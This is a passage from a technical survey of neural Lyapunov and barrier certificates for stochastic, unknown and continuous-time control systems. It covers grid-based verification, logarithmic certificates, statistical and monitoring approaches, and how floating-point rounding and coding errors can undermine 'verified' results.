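To derive the bound, follow a trajectory until it reaches the goal or a state with $V \ge 1/(1-p)$. One of these happens eventually, because $V$ keeps falling on average until then. The expected value of $V$ at the stopping state is at most its starting value, which is at most 1. Let $q$ be the probability of stopping at a state with $V \ge 1/(1-p)$. Since $V$ is never negative,

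$$\frac{q}{1-p} \le \mathbb{E}\big[V(\text{stopping state})\big] \le 1,$$

so $q \le 1-p$. In all other runs the system reaches the goal, and $V$ stays below $1/(1-p)$ on the way, so it never visits an unsafe state. The probability of success is therefore at least $p$.

For $p = 0.99$ the threshold is 100. If more than 1% of runs stopped at a value of 100 or higher, the average would exceed 1. For the drone, $V(x) = 10^{x-3}$ is 1 at the start and 100 at the unsafe distance. Its expected next value is

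$$0.95\cdot\frac{V(x)}{10} + 0.05\cdot 10\,V(x) = 0.595\,V(x),$$

so $V$ falls by about 40% per step on average. Outside the goal $V$ is at least 0.01, which gives a fixed $\varepsilon$ of 0.004 and proves that the drone lands safely with a probability of at least 99%. Raising the base from 10 to just under 19 proves 99.7%, which matches the true probability to that precision.

If there is no goal, $V$ only has to avoid increasing on average, and the same argument bounds the probability of ever becoming unsafe. $V$ is then called a stochastic barrier function. But if Gaussian noise of constant strength keeps disturbing the state, the system eventually leaves any bounded safe region with probability 1. No stochastic barrier function can then prove safety with any probability $p$ above zero, so the safety requirement has to end when the system reaches a goal or after a fixed time.

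### Checking an average on a grid

Chatterjee and colleagues survey a counterexample-guided loop that trains a policy and a certificate together. The learner starts from a policy trained by reinforcement learning and estimates each expected value by averaging over a few noise samples.

The verifier can't simply pass the decrease condition to an SMT solver, because that would require a formula for the expected value of a neural network, and no general formula is known. Chatterjee and colleagues instead use a grid with a safety margin, like the one described earlier for contraction metrics. Here every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point $\tilde x$, measured as the sum of the coordinate differences. Let $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be Lipschitz constants of the certificate, dynamics and policy. Moving from $\tilde x$ to a nearby state changes the input by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so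 under the same noise it changes the next state by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. The value of $V$ at the next state then changes by at most $L_V$ times that, and $V$ at the current state changes by at most $L_V\tau$. The condition

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\tilde x^+)\big] < V(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big),$$

therefore guarantees that $V$ decreases on average at every state near $\tilde x$.

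To bound the expected value from above, the verifier divides the noise into cells. It multiplies the probability of each cell by an upper bound on $V(\tilde x^+)$ over that cell and sums the products. For example, let $w$ be uniform between $-1$ and 1 and let $V(\tilde x^+) = 1 + w$, whose true average is 1. A single cell gives an upper bound of 2, four equal cells give 1.25 and twelve give 1.08. With two noise components, dividing each into twelve gives 144 cells, and the verifier repeats the calculation at every grid point.

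The verifier checks the conditions on starting and unsafe states using interval bounds over whole grid cells. It returns failing grid points to the learner, which keeps a separate set of counterexamples for each of the three conditions. The learner's loss includes the same margin $\tau K$, which helps prevent the stalling that Preciado describes. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024), the verifier first tests whether a failing point would pass without the margin. If so, it divides the cell more finely, and it returns to training only when it finds a point that fails even without the margin.

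The proof depends on several assumptions about the system:

- The noise distribution is known, and each step's noise is independent of the past.
- The state space is bounded, and the system never leaves it.
- The dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant. Software can compute bounds on the constants of the two networks, but the user has to supply this one.

Chatterjee and colleagues also allow unbounded noise if its components are independent. They rescale each component to lie between 0 and 1. The outermost noise cells then include arbitrarily large disturbances, but $V$ remains bounded there because the state space is bounded. Badings and colleagues assume that the noise is bounded.

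### When the grid becomes too fine

A high required probability makes the certificate steep. It has to rise from at most 1 on the starting states to at least $1/(1-p)$ on the unsafe ones, so if the two sets are a distance $d$ apart,

$$L_V \ge \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{1}{1-p} - 1\right).$$

In a two-variable linear benchmark from Badings and colleagues, the state space is a square with sides of length 3, and $d$ is 1.15. For $p = 0.99$, $L_V$ must be at least $99/1.15$, or 86. With the constants of one of their trained policies, $K$ is about $3.4\,L_V$, or 295. (Their $K$ is slightly smaller than the formula above because they use interval bounds for the current value of $V$.)

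At a state where $V = 1$ and $V$ falls by 10% on average, the margin $\tau K$ must be smaller than 0.1, so $\tau$ must be below 0.00034. A uniform grid this fine has about 79 million cells. With the same constants and side length, a four-variable system would need about $10^{17}$ cells. It has twice as many axes, and each axis needs twice as many cells because $\tau$ limits the sum of four differences instead of two.

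### Taking logarithms

Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of the certificate instead. In the drone example, the certificate $10^{x-3}$ grows tenfold with every metre, while its natural logarithm is a straight line that rises by 2.3 per metre.

If $V$ now denotes the logarithm, it must be at most 0 on the starting states and at least $\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$ on the unsafe ones. For $p = 0.99$ this threshold is 4.6 instead of 100. The decrease condition still applies to the original certificate $e^V$, so the verifier checks

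$$\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(\tilde x^+)}\big] < V_{\min} - \tau K,$$

where $V_{\min}$ is a lower bound on $V$ over the grid cell. This works because moving within the cell raises $V$ at the next state by at most $\tau K$. It therefore multiplies $e^V$ by at most $e^{\tau K}$, and this factor can be taken outside the average. The margin is now a percentage of the certificate's value instead of a fixed amount.

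For example, let $p = 0.9999$, $V_{\min} = 5$ and $\tau K = 0.02$. The logarithmic check requires the expected value of $e^V$ to be below 145.5, slightly less than $e^5 = 148.4$. A check that uses a single Lipschitz constant for $e^V$ would require the expected value to be below $-51.6$, which is impossible because $e^V$ is always positive.

The next table repeats the grid calculation for both forms. It uses the smallest Lipschitz constant that the starting and unsafe states allow and the same average decrease of about 10%.

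| Required probability | Ordinary: smallest $L_V$ | Ordinary: grid cells | Logarithmic: smallest $L_V$ | Logarithmic: grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5 | 130,000 | 1.4 | 21,000 |
| 99% | 86 | 79 million | 4.0 | 170,000 |
| 99.99% | 8,700 | $8\times10^{11}$ | 8.0 | 680,000 |
| 99.9999% | 870,000 | $8\times10^{15}$ | 12 | 1.5 million |

Trained networks are steeper than these minimums. For 99.9999%, the computed upper bound on $L_V$ averaged 84, although a slower solver showed only that the true constant was at least 15. The verifier can still finish because it uses small cells only where necessary.

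Tighter bounds on the constants also help. The usual bound multiplies the largest amplification of each layer, even if no signal passes through both. For example, a network might have two inputs and two hidden ReLU units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and output the first unit plus twice the second. The first layer can amplify a change by 5 and the second by 2, so the usual bound is 10. The first input has weight $4$ into the first unit, which counts once in the output, and weight $-1$ into the second, which counts twice, so changing this input by 1 changes the output by at most $4 + 2 = 6$. Badings and colleagues keep track of these weights and also write ReLU as half the identity plus half the absolute value, which lowers the bound to 4, the exact constant.

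The table compares the methods on four two-variable benchmarks, using ten random seeds. It lists the highest probability that each method proved in at least eight of the ten runs, with the average time in brackets. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes.

| Benchmark | Ordinary certificate, usual bounds | Logarithms only | Logarithms and tighter bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
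| Linear system, harder layout | none | 99% (668 s) | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 99.9999% (218 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |

Among systems with three variables, the full method proved a probability of 99.9999% for a linear system but only 99.99% for a planar robot. For a drone model with four variables, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in five of ten runs. Training changed the policies, so these results do not certify the original ones.

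The benchmarks are not a severe test of rare, large disturbances. In the linear system, the noise moves each coordinate by at most 0.01 per step, so a worst-case proof might also succeed there.

### Random systems in continuous time

For continuous time, Neustroev and colleagues consider stochastic differential equations, which in one variable have the form

$$dX = f(X)\,dt + g(X)\,dW.$$

Here $f$ is the rate of change without noise, $g$ is the noise strength and $W$ is a Wiener process, a continuous random motion whose change over a time $t$ is Gaussian with variance $t$. The average rate of change of a certificate is

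$$\mathcal{G}V(x) = V'(x)f(x) + \tfrac12\,g(x)^2\,V''(x).$$

The second term is the effect of the noise. If $V$ curves upwards, equal steps to the left and right change it by a positive amount on average, so the noise tends to raise $V$. For $dX = -X\,dt + dW$ and $V = x^2$, $\mathcal{G}V = -2x^2 + 1$. This is positive near the equilibrium, although $x^2$ is a valid Lyapunov function for the same system without noise.

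Suppose $V \ge 0$ is at most $\alpha$ on the starting states and at least $\beta$ on the unsafe ones, and $\mathcal{G}V$ is below a negative constant outside the goal wherever $V \le \beta$. The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least $1 - \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 100$, this bound is again 99%.

The verifier can do without noise samples or noise cells because $\mathcal{G}V$ already contains the average, but it has to bound second derivatives of the network. Neustroev and colleagues use smooth activations and interval bounds, and split any cell on which the bound on $\mathcal{G}V$ is not negative. They certified given policies for two systems with two variables each. Certifying a pendulum with a neural policy took 3.2 verification attempts on average, at 15 seconds each, and certifying a random growth model from finance took an average of 11.2, at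 21 seconds each.

The paper also states a bound on the probability of remaining in the goal forever, but its conditions do not guarantee that bound. The conditions require $V$ to decrease on average only above a lower level $\alpha$, and the stated probability that $V$ stays below a higher level $\beta$ is at least $1 - \alpha/\beta$. For $dX = -X\,dt + dW$ and $V = x^2$, the levels 1 and 100 would give at least a 99% chance that $X$ stays between $-10$ and 10 forever. Yet this process eventually exceeds every bound with probability 1. The argument limits the risk of only one excursion above $\alpha$, but the trajectory can return below $\alpha$ and leave again infinitely often. In this example the exit would take an astronomically long time, so the error affects the claim about "forever" more than any realistic mission. The paper does assume that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, but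 its own pendulum also has noise of constant strength.

### Requirements that never end

Some tasks have no final goal, such as a robot having to visit a charging station again and again. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) handles these tasks by running a small automaton alongside the system. The automaton enters an accepting state at each visit, so the certificate must prove that this happens infinitely often. The certificate is a function of both the system's state and the automaton's state.

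Their main example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3, moves by a uniform random amount between $-2$ and 1 at each step, and stops permanently if it rises above 100. The property to verify is that the walk visits the numbers at or below zero infinitely often. The walk drifts downwards, but a small fraction of runs rise above 100 and stop there. No certificate for probability 1 can therefore exist, and the method has to prove a lower probability.

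Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, split this kind of proof into two parts. They first find a set that the system stays in forever with probability at least $p$, then prove that the trajectories that stay inside satisfy the requirement with probability 1. The system therefore satisfies the requirement with probability at least $p$. The method applies whenever adding or removing a finite number of steps at the start of a trajectory doesn't affect whether it satisfies the requirement. For every such requirement, some choice of set brings the bound as close as desired to the true probability.

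In their example, a gambler wins 1 coin with probability 0.51 and loses 1 with probability 0.49, and stops only when no coins are left. Starting with 10 coins, the gambler is ruined with probability $(49/51)^{10}$, or about 67%. The gambler's fortune stays below 50 forever with a probability of about 62%. To show that these runs end in ruin, let $V$ be the distance to 50, which falls by 0.02 per round on average. The fortune therefore cannot stay between 1 and 49 forever, so a gambler who never reaches 50 must reach 0. This proves that the chance of ruin is at least about 62%, and raising the limit to 100 coins improves the bound to about 66%.

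Both methods use an algebraic solver to search for polynomial certificates, so the dynamics and policy must also be polynomial. Neither method has produced a proof for a neural policy. Chatterjee and colleagues expect their loop to work for other certificates if the state space is bounded and the certificate's conditions are inequalities between values and expected values of Lipschitz functions.

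## When the dynamics are not known

Even the proofs for random systems assume known formulas for the dynamics and the distribution of the noise. A verifier needs these formulas to bound the next state, or the rate of change, over a whole box of states. A physical robot or a closed-source simulator shows what happens from only one state at a time. Any proof about untested states needs a further assumption, and the methods differ mainly in which assumption they make.

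### A learned model and its error

One option is to fit a model $\phi$ to data and prove that $V$ decreases under the model with some margin to spare. Suppose the model's error $\|f(x,u)-\phi(x,u)\|$ is at most $e$ everywhere, and $\|\nabla V\|$ is at most $M$. Then

$$\nabla V\cdot f = \nabla V\cdot\phi + \nabla V\cdot(f-\phi) \le \nabla V\cdot\phi + Me.$$

If the verifier proves $\nabla V\cdot\phi < -Me$, then $V$ also decreases under the true dynamics. In discrete time the margin is $L_V e$, where $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V$.

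Like any fixed margin, this one leaves a region around the equilibrium where the proof fails. In the one-dimensional example with $V(x) = 1.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, one step lowers $V$ by $0.25x$ for positive $x$ and by $0.125|x|$ for negative $x$. A model error of 0.01 requires a margin of 0.0175, so the proof works only for $x > 0.07$ or $x < -0.14$.

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, derive the error bound from samples. Let $\alpha$ be the model's largest error at any sample, and let every pair of state and input lie within $\delta$ of a sample. If $K_f$ and $K_\phi$ are Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the model, then

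$$\|f-\phi\| \le K_f\,\delta + \alpha + K_\phi\,\delta.$$

The first term covers the change in $f$ between the pair and its nearest sample, and the last covers the change in $\phi$. For a path-following vehicle, the constants were 45 and 108, with $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.007$, which gives an error bound of 0.022. Since $M$ was 4.43, the certificate needed a margin of 0.099, and dReal verified it with a margin of 0.1.

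With a $\delta$ this small, a regular grid of data over states within 0.8 of the target and inputs between $-5$ and 5 has about $10^{13}$ points. Increasing $\delta$ to 0.01 reduces the grid to about 13 million points but raises the required margin to 6.8.

The formula also needs $K_f$, which Zhou and colleagues assume is known. In their experiments, they computed it from the true equations, which would not be available if the dynamics were unknown. The experiments therefore show that the method works with a correct constant, but not what happens when an engineer has to guess it. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the linearised dynamics at the equilibrium are known.

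Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties*, treat the model error as a bounded disturbance and improve the model while they train the policy and certificate. Their loss penalises large gradients of $V$, because the gradient multiplies the error. Let $M$ bound the size of the gradient and $e$ the size of the error. If $V$ decreases at a rate of at least $\kappa\|x\|^2$ under the model, it still decreases under the true dynamics wherever $\|x\|^2 > Me/\kappa$. When this holds on the boundary of a sublevel set, trajectories cannot leave the set, but they are only proved to come near the equilibrium. They infer from continuity that the error is bounded, which gives no value for $e$.

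### Equations of known form

The model error disappears if engineers know which terms appear in the equations and lack only the coefficients. For a pendulum, the terms are $\sin\theta$, $\dot\theta$ and $u$, and the coefficients depend on its mass, length and friction. In general, the dynamics are $f(x,u) = A\,Z(x,u)$, where $Z$ is the known list of terms and $A$ the unknown matrix of coefficients. Each noise-free sample gives linear equations for $A$. If there are at least as many samples as terms, and the samples are varied enough, they determine $A$ exactly.

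Hu and colleagues identify the dynamics this way, then train a policy and pass the result to dReal. When the data contain errors, they instead require the Lyapunov conditions to hold for every coefficient matrix consistent with the data.

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use the same idea to prove safety in discrete time, with a weaker condition on the barrier function. Ordinary induction proves that a property carries over from each step to the next. k-induction proves that the property holds for the first $k$ steps, and that any $k$ consecutive steps with the property lead to another. For a barrier function $B$, with $x_j$ the state $j$ steps after $x$ and some $\varepsilon \ge 0$, the conditions are

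$$B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ at every starting state}, \qquad B(x) > (k-1)\varepsilon \ \text{ at every unsafe state},$$

$$B(x_1) \le B(x) + \varepsilon \ \text{ wherever } B(x) \le (k-1)\varepsilon, \qquad B(x_k) \le B(x) \ \text{ wherever } B(x) \le 0.$$

A trajectory starts with $B \le 0$, and the last condition ensures that $B$ is at most 0 after every $k$ steps. In between, $B$ can rise at most $k-1$ times, by at most $\varepsilon$ each time, so it never reaches an unsafe value. With $k = 1$, these conditions describe an ordinary barrier function that never increases where $B \le 0$.

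In the one-dimensional example, let the starting states lie within 1 of zero and let $B = |x| - 1$. The state 1 moves to $-1.5$, which raises $B$ from 0 to 0.5, so $B$ fails the ordinary conditions. But any two steps shrink the distance by a quarter. With $k = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $B$ proves that no trajectory gets farther than 1.5 from zero. (For $k = 2$, the condition on a single step has to hold only where $B \le 0$.)

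Wooding and colleagues tested the method on a two-variable system with exponentials and squared sines. They took the coefficients from a single trajectory of length seven and trained a network with four hidden units. dReal found a counterexample to the first candidate, so they retrained the network with 20 points near it, and dReal accepted the second candidate. The accepted function fails the ordinary conditions, although another function might satisfy them.

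The proof depends on the list of terms being complete. Suppose the true system is $x^+ = 0.5x + 0.1x^3$, but the list contains only $x$. One sample at $x = 1$ gives a next state of 0.6, so the model is $x^+ = 0.6x$. This model fits the data exactly and converges from every state, while the true system starting at $x = 3$ moves to 4.2 and diverges. More samples would expose the missing term if they lay where it has a noticeable effect, but a trajectory of length seven leaves almost no spare data for checking a model with six terms.

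### Samples and a Lipschitz constant

Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, need neither a model nor a list of terms. They treat the whole closed loop as unknown and assume only that its rate of change has a known Lipschitz constant $L$. If a sample at $\bar x$ has the rate of change $\bar y$, then at any other state $x$

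$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) \le \nabla V(x)\cdot\bar y + \|\nabla V(x)\|\,L\,\|x-\bar x\|.$$

If the right side is negative, $V$ decreases at $x$, even if nobody has tested that state. Since the right side contains only known quantities, a solver can check it over a region. For example, let $V = x^2$ and suppose a sample at $x = 0.6$ has a rate of change of $-0.6$. With $L = 1$, this sample is enough to prove that $V$ decreases at every state between 0 and 1.2. With $L = 10$, it covers only the states between 0.54 and 0.66.

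The method divides the region into triangles, or tetrahedra in three dimensions, with samples at the corners. A state passes if at least one corner gives a negative bound. When dReal returns a state that fails, the method samples the system there. If the sample shows that $V$ increases at that state, the learner proposes a new quadratic $V$. Otherwise, the sample becomes another corner, so the method adds corners only where the proof requires them. If $L$ is correct, the final proof covers every state in the region except those in a small ball around the equilibrium.

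| System | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 488 | proof |
| Vehicle with the Stanley steering controller | 829 | proof |
| Path-following vehicle with a neural policy | 9,825 | proof |
| Pendulum with a neural policy | 78,182 | inconclusive |

Zhou and colleagues used nine million samples for the oscillator, although they also learned a model of the dynamics and a neural certificate. The two neural policies in the table come from their paper.

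Hsieh and colleagues used dReal with the true equations to confirm that the pendulum's candidate was valid. The proof from samples failed because the closed loop had a Lipschitz constant of about $10^4$, which would have required extremely small triangles. The constant is this large mostly because the policy's torque changes steeply with the angle. The dynamics alone, as a function of state and input, have a constant of about 33. Treating a known policy as part of the unknown system can therefore make the proof much harder.

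The number of samples needed also grows quickly with the number of variables. For one polynomial system with three variables, 500,000 samples were not enough even on a ball of radius 1.

### When the constant is an estimate

An engineer who doesn't have the equations needs another way to find the Lipschitz constant $L$. Hsieh and colleagues say their main assumption is that $L$ is known, and they suggest learning it from data. The obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two samples. This estimate can never exceed the true constant and may be far below it, so any error is on the unsafe side.

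Suppose $\dot x = -x$ at every state between 0.1 and 1, except for a narrow spike between 0.549 and 0.551, where the rate of change climbs to $+0.1$ and falls back. Ten samples at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 all miss the spike. The slope between any two of them has magnitude 1, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is $L = 1$. With this value, the sample at 0.6 alone appears to prove that $V = x^2$ decreases everywhere in the region. But every trajectory that starts above the spike stops at it. The true constant is about 650, so even a safety factor of 100 would have been too small.

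More samples make such a miss less likely, but no finite number rules it out without another assumption about $f$. Using the same data for the estimate and the check makes this worse, since a feature that falls between the samples affects neither.

*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) first estimates the Lipschitz constants of the barrier function and the dynamics. The barrier's constant is usually easy to bound because the barrier is a known network. The method then divides the region into bands by the barrier's value and samples each band at its own density. With random samples, the stated confidence is at least $(1-\theta)^q$, or about 99% for $q = 10$ and $\theta = 0.001$. This figure accounts for possible gaps between the samples, but not for an underestimate of the dynamics' constant.

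Estimated constants can also weaken proofs that otherwise use a sound solver. For the small ball around the equilibrium, Hu and colleagues need an upper bound on the second derivatives of the identified closed loop. They use the largest value found at densely sampled points, but a higher value may lie between the samples. This problem is easier to fix because they have a formula for the identified closed loop, so interval arithmetic could supply a guaranteed bound.

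### Statistical guarantees

Engineers don't need a Lipschitz constant if they accept a guarantee for most states instead of all of them. They draw $N$ states at random and test the decrease condition at each. If a share $p$ of states violates the condition, the probability that every sample passes is $(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.1\%$ and $N = 4{,}603$, this is 1%. If all 4,603 samples pass, the engineers can therefore say with 99% confidence that the condition holds for at least 99.9% of states. The required number of samples does not depend on the number of state variables.

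But a Lyapunov proof needs the inequality to hold at every state that a trajectory visits. In the example with the spike, it holds at more than 99.9% of states, yet trajectories from half of all starting states get stuck. The exceptions can also form a wide region. In 12 dimensions, a box 56% as wide as another in every direction has only 0.1% of its volume. Testing whole trajectories from random starting states measures the share of failures directly, but it only catches failures that happen before the runs end.

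*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) seeks a statistical guarantee for every state by estimating the largest value of $\dot V$ in a region. The method starts many searches at random states and moves each uphill on $\dot V$ with added noise. It divides the results into blocks, keeps the largest value from each block, and fits a distribution from extreme value theory, which describes the maxima of large samples. The fitted distribution has a finite upper endpoint at $\mu - \sigma/\xi$, where $\mu$ is its location, $\sigma$ its scale and $\xi < 0$ its shape. Repeating the fit on resampled data gives an upper confidence bound for this endpoint. The method accepts the region if the bound is negative and the distribution fits the data well enough.

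SCORE needs a formula for the dynamics because its searches follow the gradient of $\dot V$. It replaces only the exhaustive check, so for an unknown system one would have to combine it with a learned model and an error margin.

On the two-variable Van der Pol oscillator, sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of the true region of attraction. SCORE certified 83% with the same Lyapunov function at 99% confidence, and 37% with a simpler function of its own. On larger systems, with a ten-minute limit, SCORE handled up to 500 variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. Sum-of-squares programming reached 20 variables, and the best combination of a neural certificate and an SMT solver reached 10. However, these larger systems were linear, and the stability of a linear system with 500 variables can be determined exactly and quickly from the eigenvalues of its matrix. The result shows that SCORE's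 searches can run in 500 dimensions, but not that it can certify a nonlinear system of that size.

The confidence level also depends on whether the searches explore the region thoroughly. If they all miss a narrow peak of $\dot V$, that peak doesn't affect the fitted distribution, so a good fit doesn't rule it out. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a conditional certificate. The theory also assumes a single, isolated highest point. For an ordinary rounded peak in $n$ dimensions, it predicts $\xi = -2/n$, so with 500 variables the distribution's upper end lies $250\sigma$ above $\mu$. If the fit gave $\xi = -0.005$ instead of $-0.004$, this distance would fall to $200\sigma$, so a small error in $\xi$ can change the bound a lot.

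### Monitoring a running system

The last option is to let the system run and watch for violations. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* replaces the verifier in the counterexample-guided loop with a monitor. At each observed state, the monitor checks whether the system is unsafe and whether the certificate's conditions hold. It estimates the certificate's rate of change from two successive observations. The method adds states that fail either check to the training data, then retrains the policy and certificate, or only the certificate if the policy must stay fixed.

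Monitoring the certificate exposes problems that monitoring the policy alone would miss. A single step can show that a Lyapunov function increases, whereas no finite run can disprove convergence, because the trajectory might still converge later. A barrier function can also fail its conditions before the system becomes unsafe. A second, predictive monitor estimates how soon the system could become unsafe or violate a barrier condition, given a limit on its acceleration.

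The main experiment simulated a delivery drone with eight state variables flying through a city among 1,024 other drones. The policy and barrier came from an existing learning method. The table gives averages over 50 runs after repair. For the predictive monitor, it shows the setting that collected the fewest states.

| Monitor used for repair | New training states | Time spent safe | Time the barrier's rate condition held |
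|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | not measured |
| Policy and certificate | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| Predictive | 146 | 99.06% | 90.11% |

Training on certificate violations led to a larger improvement than training on unsafe states alone, and it took fewer examples. But the repaired barrier still violated its rate condition about 9% of the time, so it doesn't prove that the drone is safe. Even at the best safety rate, the drone is unsafe for about one second of a two-minute flight, which is long enough for a collision.

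In a second experiment, a ship with six state variables steered among 32 others. Its policy was already almost always safe, so the method repaired only the barrier. Two rounds of repair, using 15,000 and then 20,000 monitored runs, greatly reduced the number of violations.

The paper offers no guarantee for repaired policies and warns that repair could make a policy worse, although this never happened in the experiments. It recommends starting with a policy that is already safe at least 90% of the time. A monitor checks only the states that the system visits, so it cannot guarantee anything about the next run. The experiments used monitoring to collect training data, and the paper leaves monitoring during deployment to future work. During deployment, a warning would help only if the system still had time and a safe way to react. Shielding methods switch to a backup policy known to be safe,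 but the paper's method does not assume that one exists.

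## What a "verified" result still depends on

When a verifier accepts a certificate, it has proved a formula about a mathematical model of a machine. The proof establishes the machine's stability or safety only if the code checked the intended formula, the onboard computer calculates nearly the same function as the policy in that formula, and the model describes the machine closely enough.

### Errors in the checking code

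The aircraft check by Wu and colleagues was flawed because of a small coding error. To decide which states lay near the equilibrium, their code used the smallest coordinate in magnitude instead of the largest. Yang and colleagues reproduced the published results with the faulty code, so rerunning it would not have exposed the mistake.

Yang and colleagues also mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems in the 2019 work of Chang and colleagues, without describing them. One documented error is that the vehicle policy's target is not an equilibrium. Chang and colleagues also promise an "end-to-end correctness guarantee" in their abstract, but for the ducted fan and the balancing robot, dReal checked only relaxed conditions. If a relaxed condition lets $V$ rise slowly, for example, trajectories can leave a sublevel set that the original condition would have made invariant. The six-variable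 fan result is therefore weaker than a proof of the original conditions.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) rechecked certificates from five existing methods, each run on the systems it supports, 51 in total. The methods verified 19 of these systems under their own conditions, which may exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium or accept a solver's tolerance. Only 11 of the 19 results passed under the exact conditions. Of the other eight, four were inconclusive because dReal returned "δ-sat", and four, all from a sum-of-squares method, failed. These eight results depended on relaxed conditions, but the systems may still be stable or safe.

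### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$ again, because the format cannot represent $2^{24}+1$. The order of additions can therefore change the result. Adding 512 ones, then $2^{24}$, then $-2^{24}$ gives the correct sum, 512. Adding the ones to $2^{24}$ one at a time and then subtracting $2^{24}$ gives 0.

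Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity hid sums like this in a network that recognises handwritten digits (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). In one version, the network works normally if the sum is nonzero and gives wrong answers if it is 0. A verifier that adds the ones first gets 512, so its bounds exclude 0, but another computer may add the numbers in a different order and get 0. With an easier variant, the network's accuracy on one graphics processor was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

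All eight verifiers in the study, including β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds, missed the hidden switch that uses the sum of 512 ones and another that reacts to the number format. All eight detected the easier variant. Szász and colleagues never saw the sum of 512 ones trigger in the eight computing environments they tried, so for that switch the failure is possible in deployment but has not been observed. They prove that interval bounds cover the deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules.

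An attacker built those networks to fail, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested three ordinarily trained image classifiers. The certifier has formally verified code and calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. It guarantees that no image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given image changes the network's answer. Murray found false guarantees, but only for $\varepsilon$ between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the standard values, between 0.14 and 0.3, a search found no false guarantees for the test images.

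Changing the weights made the problem serious. Murray added one million to every unit in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic, the two changes almost exactly cancel. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the signal's detail. The classifier still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, the search found an image within the guaranteed distance that the network classified differently. The same change to a classifier of colour photographs produced 370 false guarantees, or 7.9% of those issued. The attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) had already found violations within the certified distance of unaltered test images.

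The verifier's own arithmetic is another source of error. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, so a bound barely above zero may be positive only because of rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that specially chosen weights can make CROWN, the method α,β-CROWN builds on, return wrong results. Rounding also makes it hard to settle disagreements between tools. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification within a small tolerance, so a proof and a refutation of the same property could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

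None of these demonstrations involves a control policy. In a control system, only the policy runs on the machine, so rounding in the certificate matters only inside the verifier. Small rounding errors in the policy act like a small disturbance. For $x^+ = 0.9x + e$ with $|e| \le 10^{-6}$, $V = |x|$ still decreases wherever $|x| > 10^{-5}$. An error this small matters little for stability, but someone has to bound it, because a network with very large weights that nearly cancel can have much larger errors.

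Murray computes such a bound for classifiers. The method keeps the guarantee for real arithmetic and separately bounds how much rounding can change the outputs for any input within $\varepsilon$ of the image. The highest-scoring class must then lead by enough to cover both the input perturbation and the rounding. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the experiments use a separate Python implementation that has not been proved correct. The theory also requires activations that introduce no rounding, so it allows ReLU but not tanh.

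### From the model to the machine

A discrete-time proof covers the system's state only at each time step, not between steps. A drone flying at 10 metres per second with a step of 0.05 seconds moves half a metre per step. It could hit a tree trunk 20 centimetres wide even though its position is safe at every step.

A continuous-time proof usually assumes that the policy reacts continuously, but a computer updates the policy's output at intervals. For the system $\dot x = u$ with the policy $u = -30x$, every trajectory converges to 0 in continuous time. If the computer updates $u$ every 0.1 seconds and holds it constant in between, the next state is $x - 3x = -2x$, so the distance from 0 doubles at every update.

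Delays can also make a verified policy unstable. With $x^+ = x + u$ and $u = -1.5x$, the distance from 0 halves at each step. If each measurement arrives one step late, the closed loop becomes

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - 1.5\,x(t-1),$$

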